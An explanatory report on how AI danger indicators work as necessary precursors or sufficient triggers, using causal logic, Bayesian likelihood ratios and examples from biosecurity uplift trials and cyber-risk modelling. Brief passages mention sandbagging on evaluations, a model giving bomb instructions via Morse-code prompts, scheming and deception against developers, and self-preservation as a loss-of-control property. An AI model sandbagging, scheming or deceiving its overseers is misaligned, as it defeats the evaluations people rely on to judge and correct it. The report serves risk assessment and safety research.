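# Necessary precursors and sufficient triggers as warning indicators for AI danger

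## What makes an indicator a necessary precursor or a sufficient trigger?

Warning indicators for AI danger are observable facts, such as test results, incidents or new abilities in a model, that developers and governments watch because they bear on whether some serious harm is coming. Some indicators track a necessary precursor, which is a condition the harm requires, so its absence is reassuring. Others are used to show that the harm has begun or will follow, and a condition or sign whose presence is enough to show this is a sufficient trigger. The distinction is an old one in logic and the philosophy of causation, and for AI it determines what people can conclude from a passed or failed test.

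Suppose the feared event is that a person with no laboratory training uses a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to make a dangerous virus. Laboratory work often fails, and a novice working alone would need the model to find out what went wrong. If the model cannot troubleshoot laboratory work, the novice cannot make the virus this way, however much biology the model can recite. If a novice with access to the model completes a full and safe stand-in for the dangerous procedure, that is evidence of danger, but not proof, because the novice might have managed without the model and might never get hold of the dangerous materials.

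Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial close to this case, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core of the workflow was completed by 4 of the 77 people who could use LLMs and 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. Someone who saw only one of the successes with LLM access could easily have concluded, wrongly, that novices needed an LLM to complete the work.

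The trial also suggests what missing troubleshooting looks like. In the molecular-cloning task, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts. Their analysis suggests that bad advice held the novices back, as well as their lack of hands-on skill. It also shows that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models, so any reassurance from the trial applies only to the models that Hong and colleagues tested.

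### Definitions, and the two inferences that hold

Here, an outcome is the harmful event or state that an indicator warns of, stated with a time window. It must be specific enough to turn out true or false, such as "A novice uses a publicly available model to produce a pandemic-capable virus before the end of next year." "AI-assisted bioterrorism" is too vague. Developers' own definitions are often not specific enough either. OpenAI's criterion for severe harm, for example, is death or injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes this criterion and finds it still vague, because OpenAI does not apply it to specific risks or attach probabilities.

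An indicator is anything observable that gives evidence about whether the outcome will occur. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) defines A as necessary for B if the absence of A guarantees the absence of B, and as sufficient for B if the presence of A guarantees the presence of B. For example, holding a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery but not sufficient.

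If a necessary condition for an outcome is absent, the outcome will not occur. If a sufficient condition is present, the outcome will occur or has begun. The presence of a necessary condition or the absence of a sufficient one is not enough to determine whether the outcome will occur.

| | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessary precursor** | Nothing certain. This obstacle is gone, and the remaining conditions decide whether the outcome follows. | The outcome will not occur, at least by the stated route and within the window. |
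| **Sufficient trigger** | The outcome will occur or has begun. | Nothing certain. The outcome may still come about in some other way. |

A reading in either of those cells can still raise or lower a sensible estimate of the danger, though it cannot settle the question.

Swartz points out that necessity and sufficiency are converses, so if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. Winning the lottery is enough to show that someone held a ticket, though winning did not produce the ticket. Similarly, an outbreak of a virus that could only have come from a laboratory shows that somebody completed every step of making it. A sufficient trigger can therefore be either a cause of the outcome or a symptom of it, such as a sign of harm already under way.

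### Necessary for whom, and against what?

Whether an indicator is a necessary precursor or a sufficient trigger depends on the harm and on what the actor already has. A novice may need a model's help to troubleshoot a failed cell culture, while a trained virologist can rescue it herself and loses little without the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this using gates and ladders. A gate is the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder is what the actor can bring to it, such as expertise, money, materials and access, and AI may add some of the missing rungs. An ordinary person who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still lacks centrifuges and fissile material and remains far from the gate, whereas a state that already runs a civilian nuclear industry may lack little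 except the knowledge.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a threat actor by six attributes: technical skill, existing knowledge of the field, level of organization, access to equipment and facilities, money, and how long it can keep going. A difference in any one of these can mean that one attacker must get an ability from the model while another would merely find the model's help convenient.

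Whether a condition is necessary depends on the route as well as the actor. A route is one causal path to the outcome, made up of conditions that must all hold. Someone who steals a finished pathogen from a laboratory needs no help with cell culture, so troubleshooting help is necessary only for the route on which a novice builds the virus with the model's help. Analysts use a threat model to set out who or what could cause the outcome and by which routes. The absence of a condition rules out the outcome only if every route requires that condition.

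Defences also change which conditions are necessary or sufficient. An attacker who has to buy DNA must get past screening only if the manufacturers screen their orders. Without screening, a model's inability to help with that step is no longer reassuring. Similarly, a working exploit is enough to break into an unpatched server, but it will no longer work on that server a day later if the operator has installed the fix.

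Time is the easiest of these to forget. An inability that blocks someone for eight weeks need not block the same person for a year. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had 39 four-hour sessions. Those with LLMs did not finish the workflow more often than those without, but at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of them had completed the step. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually.

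So a full claim of necessity is something like "without this ability in the model, this actor cannot bring about this outcome by this route, against these defences, before this date." Leaving out any one of these qualifications may well make the claim false.

### Why most indicators are neither kind outright

*Causes and Conditions* (1965), by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, gives the standard account of conditions that are neither necessary nor sufficient. In his example, experts examine a damaged house and conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused the fire. They do not think the short-circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house. Nor do they think it was sufficient, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie argued that they mean the short-circuit was an indispensable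 part of a set of conditions, including the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, that were together enough for the fire, although other sets would also have been enough. He called this an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

In symbols, let P be the result, A the factor of interest, X everything else in A's set, and Y all the other sets that would produce P. Then A is an INUS condition of P when

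P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y,

and neither A nor X is enough alone. For the virus, A might be a model that troubleshoots reliably. X would include a person who wants to do harm, a laboratory, the materials, some months of work and nobody noticing. Y would include the trained expert who needs no model, and the thief. The model's skill is not sufficient because any part of X may be missing, and it is not necessary because of Y.

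Necessary precursors and sufficient triggers are the limiting cases of this scheme. A is necessary if it appears in every set that could produce the result, and sufficient if it needs no X. Real indicators seldom meet either condition unless we hold some background conditions fixed, which Mackie calls the causal field. If the field includes only novices who build the virus themselves and have no expert to ask, Y drops out and A is necessary. If it includes only a well-equipped group that has the materials and the intent, is unwatched, and lacks only troubleshooting, X is already in place and the same capability is sufficient.

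On this view, many disagreements over whether some ability is "the" danger sign are disagreements about the field. Mackie thought it largely arbitrary whether a feature counts as a condition or as part of the field, but he insisted that it cannot be both at once. So an analyst who assumes a determined and well-supplied attacker to call an AI capability sufficient for disaster cannot then cite the scarcity of such attackers as a reason for calm.

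Mackie also observed that most causal knowledge is "gappy". People can know that short-circuits cause fires without being able to list all of X and Y. He argued that gappy knowledge is good enough to explain a fire afterwards but supports only tentative predictions. This is a problem for warning indicators, which have to work beforehand. A claim that an indicator is sufficient fails if an item in X was overlooked, and a claim that the outcome cannot happen fails if a route in Y was overlooked.

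### Coming before, being required, turning up alongside

Coming earlier is all that "precursor" means in everyday English, but it does not make an indicator a necessary precursor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the example of a cock that crows before every sunrise. It also retells a case from Bertrand Russell, in which factory hooters sound in Manchester and workers in London regularly leave for home afterward. Silencing the hooters would not keep anyone in London at work, because the clock causes both the hooting and the departures.

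The falling barometer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* has the same structure. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and then brings the storm. The barometer is an excellent warning but doesn't cause the storm, which would still come if someone smashed the instrument. Under a rough test from Mackie's later work, an earlier event was causally required if someone could have prevented the result by preventing that event.

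*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint, describes a signal that appears during an AI model's training before a particular capability does. The signal combines activity in an internal circuit (a group of network components that does one job) with early traces of the behaviour. It appeared at about 84% of the training time that the capability took to emerge. This ratio held up in a blind test, though the preprint offers only a hypothesis for why. Such a signal could be very useful for forecasting, but it is a necessary precursor only if the capability cannot emerge without it, and appearing regularly beforehand does not show that. Either half of the signal alone gives false alarms in some conditions, so the preprint recommends testing any such warning on training runs in which researchers have deliberately blocked the capability.

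A high score on a written virology test is also closer to the barometer than to the short-circuit. The score and the model's practical usefulness both depend on what the model has learned, so they tend to rise together, but nobody needs the score to make a virus. Gains on written tasks also don't always carry over to the laboratory. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the laboratory trial, where people had to carry out the work, there was no such difference in completions.

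### Two meanings of "trigger"

A trigger can be a condition that causes the outcome, as a spark sets off an explosion. In law and company policy, the word usually means a reading, agreed in advance, that prompts a response. This report uses "action threshold" for the second meaning, because crossing one determines what people should do but is not necessarily a sign that harm is coming.

In OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a "High" threshold marks capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" one marks capabilities that present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat. Reaching either threshold calls for stronger safeguards under the company's policy, but it does not mean that severe harm will follow. Setting such a threshold is a decision, and its timing matters. *What Makes an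 Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to define and agree on thresholds while they design a test, because a dispute then does far less damage than one over existing results.

An action threshold can be set at a necessary precursor, to leave time to prepare, or at a sufficient trigger, to start an emergency response. It can also be set too late to give any warning. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that most reporting duties in the EU AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, begin only after harm has occurred. It reads SB 53 as counting the theft of a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage results. A developer may detect the theft but never learn of a resulting injury, which happens outside its systems. One SB 53 provision, covering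 models that use deception against their developer to subvert controls, applies without confirmed harm.

### The capability and the test for it

Most of the disputed indicators are results from dangerous-capability evaluations. CSIS counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the aim of an evaluation as finding out whether a system is approaching or has passed a level of capability that unlocks severe harm. Evaluators cannot test this directly, because nobody may let an amateur try to build a bioweapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Some proxy tasks are sets of questions on topics such as pathogen synthesis. In others, the model uses tools to attempt activities that an attack might require. In human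 uplift trials, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, people attempt a difficult task with the model's help, ideally alongside a group that works without it.

A test score is therefore evidence about a capability, which is in turn a condition of the harm. Even if the capability is strictly necessary for the harm, a passing score is not, because a model can have an ability that a test fails to bring out. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this gap mathematically by separating how dangerous a system is, y, from the rate at which tests detect that level of danger, r(y). When r(y) is low, a dangerous system may still get a clean result because the test is weak.

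How low it is in practice depends heavily on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get the best performance a model can give. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that thresholds are meaningful only with a rigorous evaluation process. Among other things, it requires that testers have access to versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous requests, that they be allowed to train the model further, and that there be checks for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites a system that was found, only after release, to consistently give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

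The same document separates capability from propensity, which is how inclined a system is to use an ability. A human attacker who directs the model supplies the intent. If the worry is that a model will do harm on its own initiative, propensity becomes another condition in Mackie's X, and a capability test does not measure it.

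## How far should each kind of signal change our estimate of danger?

For the reasons Mackie gave, almost no real indicator is strictly necessary or strictly sufficient. An analyst can still use the distinction by restating it in terms of probability. For example, "the outcome cannot occur without this" becomes "the outcome would seldom occur without this", and the analyst can then calculate how far the indicator should change the estimate of danger.

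Let D mean that a particular model is dangerous, in the sense that releasing it would lead to the stated outcome within the stated window. Let I mean that the model has an indicator, such as a passing score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. P(I given D) is then the probability that a dangerous model has the indicator, and P(I given not-D) is the probability that a harmless one does. If the indicator is strictly necessary, every dangerous model has it, so P(I given D) = 1. If it is strictly sufficient, no harmless model has it, so P(I given not-D) = 0.

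Political scientists use the same two equations in process tracing, a method of judging explanations of a single event by the traces they should have left. A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true, and a smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would exist only if it is true. Humphreys and Jacobs note in *Supplementary Materials for "Mixing Methods"* that even the early accounts, which described these tests in terms of necessity and sufficiency, treated a passed hoop test as mild support and a missing smoking gun as mild counterevidence. How much either result should change our estimate depends on the two probabilities.

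### Deriving the likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of danger once the indicator has appeared:

P(D given I) = P(I given D) × P(D) / P(I)

The same formula holds for not-D. Dividing one by the other cancels P(I) and leaves a relation between odds, where the odds of danger are its probability divided by the probability of no danger (so 10% is odds of 1 to 9):

odds of danger after seeing I = odds before × P(I given D) / P(I given not-D)

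The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if the danger is real than if it is not. When the indicator is absent, the ratio uses the complements:

likelihood ratio of absence = (1 − P(I given D)) / (1 − P(I given not-D))

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, a larger one raises it, and a smaller one lowers it. For example, in the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, completing the core workflow has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 as evidence that a participant had an LLM, which is almost no evidence either way.

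If a precursor is strictly necessary for danger, the numerator of the absence ratio is zero, so the precursor's absence brings the odds of danger to zero, whatever they were before. Its presence has a ratio of 1 / P(I given not-D), which raises the odds a lot if harmless models rarely have the precursor and very little if most of them do. If a trigger is strictly sufficient, the denominator of the presence ratio is zero, so the trigger's presence makes the odds infinite and danger certain. Its absence has a ratio of 1 − P(I given D). If most dangerous models never set the trigger off, this ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

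When a precursor is only mostly necessary, or a trigger only mostly sufficient, these zeros become small numbers. A precursor's absence ratio is proportional to its misses, the share of dangerous models that lack it. A trigger's presence ratio is inversely proportional to its false alarms, so doubling them halves the ratio.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, and no study has measured them. Suppose an analyst gives a new model a 10% probability of being dangerous before testing it. The near-necessary precursor is a passing score on a hard troubleshooting test. The near-sufficient trigger is a supervised trial in which novices using the model complete a safe stand-in for the whole procedure far more often than novices without it.

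| | P(I given D) | P(I given not-D) | Likelihood ratio if present | Danger if present | Likelihood ratio if absent | Danger if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near-necessary precursor** | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 26% | 0.07 | 0.8% |
| **Near-sufficient trigger** | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 77% | 0.71 | 7.3% |

If 100 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, the precursor appears in 95 of the dangerous models and 270 of the harmless ones, so 95 of the 365 models that have it are dangerous, or 26%. Of the 635 models without it, only 5 are dangerous. The trigger appears in 30 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, so 30 of the 39 models that have it are dangerous, or 77%. But 70 of the 961 models without the trigger are also dangerous, so its absence is only slightly reassuring.

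At this prior, a higher error rate weakens the trigger much more than the precursor. If the precursor's miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the probability of danger after a failed test rises from 0.8% to 1.6%, and even at a 20% miss rate it is only about 3%. If the trigger's false alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%, the probability of danger after a positive result drops from 77% to 40%. At 10% it drops to 25%, slightly below the probability after a positive precursor test. Because there are nine harmless models for every dangerous one, a few extra false alarms per hundred harmless models can outnumber the true alarms.

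A model can fail a test for a skill it has. Suppose that troubleshooting skill is strictly necessary for the harm and that 30% of harmless models also have it, but that the test detects the skill only half the time. Then P(I given D) is 0.5 and P(I given not-D) is 0.15, so a failed test lowers the estimated probability of danger only from 10% to about 6%.

The prior matters as much as the indicator. At a prior of 1%, the same trigger raises the estimate of danger only to 23%, because out of 1,000 models, the 990 harmless ones would produce about ten false alarms and the ten dangerous ones about three true alarms. At a prior of 90%, the absence of the precursor still leaves the estimate at 39%. Humphreys and Jacobs argue that we can't say in general how decisive a kind of test is, because the change in belief also depends on what was plausible beforehand. They therefore reject the common view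 that a failed hoop test is devastating to a theory. Similarly, if nearly everyone the police observe is innocent, most of the people seen holding smoking guns will be innocent too.

### When nearly every model has the precursor

Suppose the precursor becomes common among harmless models, so that P(I given not-D) rises from 0.30 to 0.90 while P(I given D) stays at 0.95. Of the 1,000 models, 95 dangerous and 810 harmless ones now have it. A model with the precursor therefore has a 95 in 905 chance of being dangerous, or 10.5%, which is barely above the analyst's initial estimate of 10%. A passing score no longer identifies a much riskier group, because about 90% of all models now pass.

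The precursor's absence is also less informative. Only 95 models lack it, and the same 5 dangerous exceptions are a larger share of them, so a model that fails the test has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous instead of 0.8%. If the precursor were strictly necessary, there would be no exceptions and its absence would still rule out danger, but only for the 90 in 1,000 models that would fail the test. Evaluators see something similar when models saturate a test, scoring so high that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.

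Social scientists know this as the problem of trivial necessary conditions. Braumoeller and Goertz studied necessary conditions in *The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000), and Goertz later developed a way to tell trivial ones from those that matter. Ragin, in *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006), describes a trivial necessary condition as one that is strongly present in most cases, whether or not they show the outcome. Grievances may be necessary for a social movement to form, but people nearly always have grievances, so a lack of them seldom holds a movement back. The absence of concerted repression is a necessary condition that matters, because movements often meet repression. In Ragin's starker example, almost all heroin addicts in the United States once drank milk, but nobody considers milk a gateway drug for that reason.

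Ragin measures the two properties separately. For a necessary condition, consistency is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the condition. In the worked example this is P(I given D), which stays at 95% after the precursor becomes common. Coverage is the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome, and it falls from 26% to 10.5%. An analyst who checked only consistency would miss this drop. This seems to be a common problem in practice. *Realists and Idealists in QCA*, part of a debate over qualitative comparative analysis (a method for finding necessary and sufficient conditions across cases), reports that conditions which pass the consistency test are often empirically trivial.

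When the outcome is rare, as AI catastrophes presumably are, coverage is best judged against the base rate, which is the share of all models that are dangerous. With a prior of 1%, the original precursor has a coverage of only 3.1%, but that is about three times the base rate. If coverage and the base rate are nearly equal, the precursor's presence carries almost no information.

Danger can remain or grow even when a precursor has become too common to help tell dangerous models from safe ones. The calculation held the prior at 10% while the ability spread, which would be reasonable only if something else had improved, such as DNA screening or the safeguards around the models. Without such an improvement, the models that gain the ability may turn out like those that already had it, of which 26% were dangerous. The share of dangerous models would then climb toward 26%, so the spread of the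 ability would be a reason to raise the prior for all models.

### The clinical rule for ruling in and ruling out

A near-necessary precursor is like a sensitive medical test, and a near-sufficient trigger is like a specific one. A test's sensitivity, P(I given D), is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive. Its specificity, 1 − P(I given not-D), is the proportion of people without the disease who test negative. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford teaches a rule of thumb for such tests with two mnemonics. SnNout means that when sensitivity is high, a negative result rules the disease out. SpPin means that when specificity is extremely high, say over 95%, a positive result tends to rule it in.

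However, the rule leaves out half of each likelihood ratio. In *Ruling a diagnosis in or out with “SpPIn” and “SnNOut”*, Pewsner, Battaglia and colleagues (2004) checked tests that a textbook and several websites had listed as conclusive. On one website, the clinical criteria for Alzheimer's disease were said to rule the disease out because their sensitivity was 93%. But their specificity was only 23%, so most people without Alzheimer's also met the criteria, which serve as the precursor here. A negative result had a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and left a 25% probability of the disease in the population studied.

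A third heart sound, as a sign of heart failure, resembles the near-sufficient trigger. It was 99% specific but only 24% sensitive, with a likelihood ratio of 18 when present. In general practice, where 16% of the patients had heart failure, hearing it raised the probability to 77%, which Pewsner and colleagues thought was too low to rule in the disease with confidence. If the prior were 50%, as it might be in a cardiology clinic, the same sound would raise the probability to 95%.

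Pewsner and colleagues also found that many of the sensitivities and specificities were doubtful. CEBM's example of SnNout is the loss of a visible pulse in the veins of the retina, with a sensitivity of 100% for high pressure inside the skull. They traced the claim that a visible pulse excludes high pressure to a study that compared patients known to have it with people nobody suspected of having it. Leaving out borderline cases, known as spectrum bias, can exaggerate both sensitivity and specificity. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to calibrate a test on a model deliberately trained to be dangerous and a small, old model that is plainly harmless. The test might separate these two perfectly and still fail on the models in between, which are the ones developers have to decide about.

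Small samples are the other difficulty. One study suggested that patients with no history of ankle swelling could not have ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. But it included only 15 patients with ascites, and the result was compatible with a sensitivity as low as 68%. At that sensitivity, a patient with no history of swelling would still have a 16% chance of ascites.

### Where the probabilities could come from

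We cannot estimate P(I given D) from past cases if the catastrophe has never happened. For example, there has been no AI-assisted pandemic, so nobody can count how many of the models that led to one had passed a troubleshooting test beforehand. P(I given not-D) is somewhat easier to estimate, because evaluators can test models that people have used widely without a known disaster. But such a model may still be dangerous, because a disaster could still happen within the time window or nobody capable may have tried to cause one.

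Researchers who want numbers therefore break the outcome into steps and look for data on each. A Bayesian network is a diagram of these steps in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables feeding into it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from the risk of cyberattacks without AI, for which baseline data can be gathered, and adjusts the steps using models' performance on benchmarks of hacking tasks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends Bayesian networks, but cautions that their value depends on the data behind the parameters. Evaluations typically cover narrow skills and set only a lower bound on what a model can do, so an analyst who treats the scores as a full measure of ability will probably underestimate how often evaluations miss a danger.

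When there are no data on a step in an attack, someone has to guess how likely it is to succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a prompt that asks an LLM to imagine a model that can consistently solve a certain benchmark task but none harder. The LLM then estimates how often a given kind of attacker with access to that model would succeed at one step against a given target, and includes a minimum and a maximum. According to the prompt, the inference is less certain when the benchmark task and the attack step come from more distant fields. This method makes the assumptions explicit and easy to compare, but the resulting probability is still an opinion.

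Experiments on people could replace some of the guesses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using existing trials of how much older models helped people do harmful tasks to train a statistical model that predicts this help from benchmark scores. Developers could then forecast cheaply how much a minor new version would help, and run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast exceeds a set threshold. However, the trials measure help with a task, not whether a disaster follows. The forecast would also be least reliable when people most want it, for a model much more capable than those in the data.

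In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model, and the same result can be weak or strong evidence depending on which failure rates the analyst compares. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a rate of one harmful output in 1,000 trials with a rate of one in 2,000. If 520 roughly independent trials produce no harmful outputs, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate is 0.77. If they produce one, the ratio is 1.54. With a prior of 10% that the model has the higher rate, the clean record lowers the estimate to 7.9%, and the single failure raises it to 14.6%. If the two candidate rates were instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean record would have a ratio of about 0.07 and would lower the 10% prior to 0.8%.

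The paper also warns against confusing whether a model can produce a harmful output with how often it does. If testers can reproduce the output by a procedure that gives a false positive with probability ε, the finding has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε for the claim that the model can produce it. That ratio may be very large, but it doesn't measure how often the output occurs, so comparing it with the 0.77 doesn't show that failures are vastly more informative than clean records.

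None of these methods gives P(I given D) for the harmful event itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists how to infer rare or suppressed capabilities as a research topic, so even the share of dangerous abilities that tests miss is largely unknown. Two careful analysts can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same failed test. An analyst who starts with a 10% probability of danger and assumes a 5% miss rate would lower that probability to 0.8%. Another who starts at 30% and assumes a 20% miss rate would lower it only to 11%, which is still above the first analyst's starting estimate.

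An analyst may not need exact error rates, however. In the worked example, a positive trigger makes danger more likely than not as long as fewer than about 1 in 30 harmless models (3.3%) set off a false alarm. A failed precursor test leaves the probability of danger below 5% as long as the test misses fewer than about a third of dangerous models. People who disagree about whether the test misses 5% or 15% of dangerous models may still agree that it misses less than a third.

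## Why is necessity easier to argue than sufficiency?

Analysts can usually make a better case that an ability is necessary for a disaster than that it is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they only have to show that the harm cannot happen without it, whereas sufficiency requires them to show that everything else the harm needs is already in place. For the novice who wants to make a virus, this includes the intent, the materials and the failure of every defence. Most of these are facts about people and institutions, which a test of the model cannot reveal.

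A model cannot cause a harm without the capabilities that harm requires, but it might have them and still do no harm. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that most people have many of the capabilities that evaluators call dangerous, but norms and incentives keep them from doing harm. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives two key requirements for the commonly discussed scenarios in which AI escapes human control: AI systems must have much greater capabilities than today's, and they must use them to undermine control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the risk depends heavily on how critical the systems around the AI are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do.

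Evaluators can also test more easily for a missing ability than for abilities sufficient to cause harm. They can give a model a safe laboratory problem and see whether it fails, but they cannot let it try to start a pandemic.

### What the numbers guarantee

Harm by a given route requires every condition on that route to hold, so it can be no more likely than the least likely condition. If there is a 5% chance that a model can troubleshoot cell culture well enough, there is at most a 5% chance that a novice who depends on this help will make the virus. This is true however many would-be attackers there are, and whether or not the conditions are related.

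Sufficiency is harder to establish because doubts about the separate conditions add up. Suppose a route has five conditions and each has a 90% chance of holding. Each then fails 10% of the time. In the worst case no two of them ever fail together, so something fails 50% of the time and all five conditions hold only in the other 50%. In general, for n conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all n hold) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

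where a negative number on the left simply means that nothing is guaranteed. If the five conditions are independent, the joint probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It reaches 90% only if they always fail together. An analyst who wanted to guarantee 90% without knowing how the conditions are related could do so by showing that each had a 98% chance of holding.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how uncertain an estimate of a whole chain can be. They divide an attack on a company's network into eight phases and assign each a probability of success, given that the earlier phases succeeded. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.084 for the full attack. Their other estimate, 0.60, comes from a cyber range, a simulated corporate network where Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs. They treat these as two estimates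 of the same quantity and call the sevenfold gap an open question. Neither estimate is very reliable, since an earlier evaluation found 3 completions in 10 and a range is not a real company with real defenders.

An upper bound based on one condition can also be wrong. The least likely phase in that chain has a probability of 0.50, so the full attack should succeed at most half the time. The result from the range is slightly above this, but ten runs are too few to show that the bound is wrong. An analyst can check the bound by re-examining only that phase, whereas an error in any of the eight phases would change the product.

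### Necessary on every route

All of this assumes that the harm requires several conditions at once. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two models of AI catastrophe. In Joseph Carlsmith's, six conditions are all necessary, so preventing any one of them is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Nate Soares models it as the result of any one of several sufficient conditions, which means that people who want to argue that we are safe have to rule out all of them. According to the entry, real disasters can mix the two, for example by requiring either A and B together or C alone.

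A condition is necessary for the outcome as a whole only if every route to that outcome requires it, including routes nobody has thought of. A single counterexample therefore refutes a claim of necessity.

Google DeepMind made a claim of this kind in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and what setting it is in) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of severe harm without such stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company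 CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The Knight Capital loss was below the $1 billion financial threshold the reviewers set for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, so neither is an example of scheming. But DeepMind's argument for the stealth requirement depended on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike outage is good evidence against that. A misaligned model with similar access might need only one bad change to be accepted to cause such harm. DeepMind could restrict its claim to harms that require long concealment, but then the safety case would cover fewer of the ways the model could be dangerous.

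Claims of necessity can also be less strict than they sound. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assess the evidence for eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and situational awareness. They call these properties "necessary for loss of control" in their summary, but say in their introduction that the properties contribute to it. If all eight were strictly necessary, loss of control could be no more probable than the least probable property. Yet they rate situational awareness "weakly implausible" and loss of control "weakly plausible". These ratings describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, so they don't strictly contradict the claim of necessity, but they suggest that Uuk and colleagues are treating the properties as contributing factors. They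 also leave out passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI until oversight becomes impractical. In that case, the AI might not need to deceive anyone or protect itself.

The cyber model also includes more than one route to harm. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold that a model crosses if it ever completes the full attack on the range. They estimate that a publicly available model at the level of Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. For a model that never completes the range, they still estimate $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and other crimes that do not require the full attack. They chose the figures to illustrate the method and warn that the split between routes is a modelling choice. Even so, large losses in their model clearly do not require the ability to complete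 the range.

### A bound on the total risk

The total risk can still be bounded when no single condition is necessary on every route. The outcome occurs only if someone or something completes at least one route, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the probabilities of the routes. The probability of each listed route is in turn at most that of its least likely condition. If we call these m₁ to mₖ for k listed routes, and u is the probability of the outcome by any unlisted route, then

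P(outcome) ≤ m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ + u

Suppose an analyst lists three routes to a deliberate release of a virus: a novice builds it with a model's help, a trained group uses a model to save time, and a thief takes a finished pathogen from a laboratory. If the least likely condition that each route requires has a probability of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 respectively, the total risk is at most 0.10 + u, where u is the probability of a release by a route not on the list. With u at 0.01, the bound is 11%. With u at 0.10, it is 20%, and it would still be 10% if the analyst showed that all three listed routes were impossible.

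Testing the listed routes does not reduce u, so a developer who wants an all-clear for the outcome as a whole needs a separate argument that u is small. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic at one time promised in its policy to make a convincing argument that no threat model left out of its evaluations carried substantial risk. The review objected that the policy did not explain how Anthropic would make this argument in practice.

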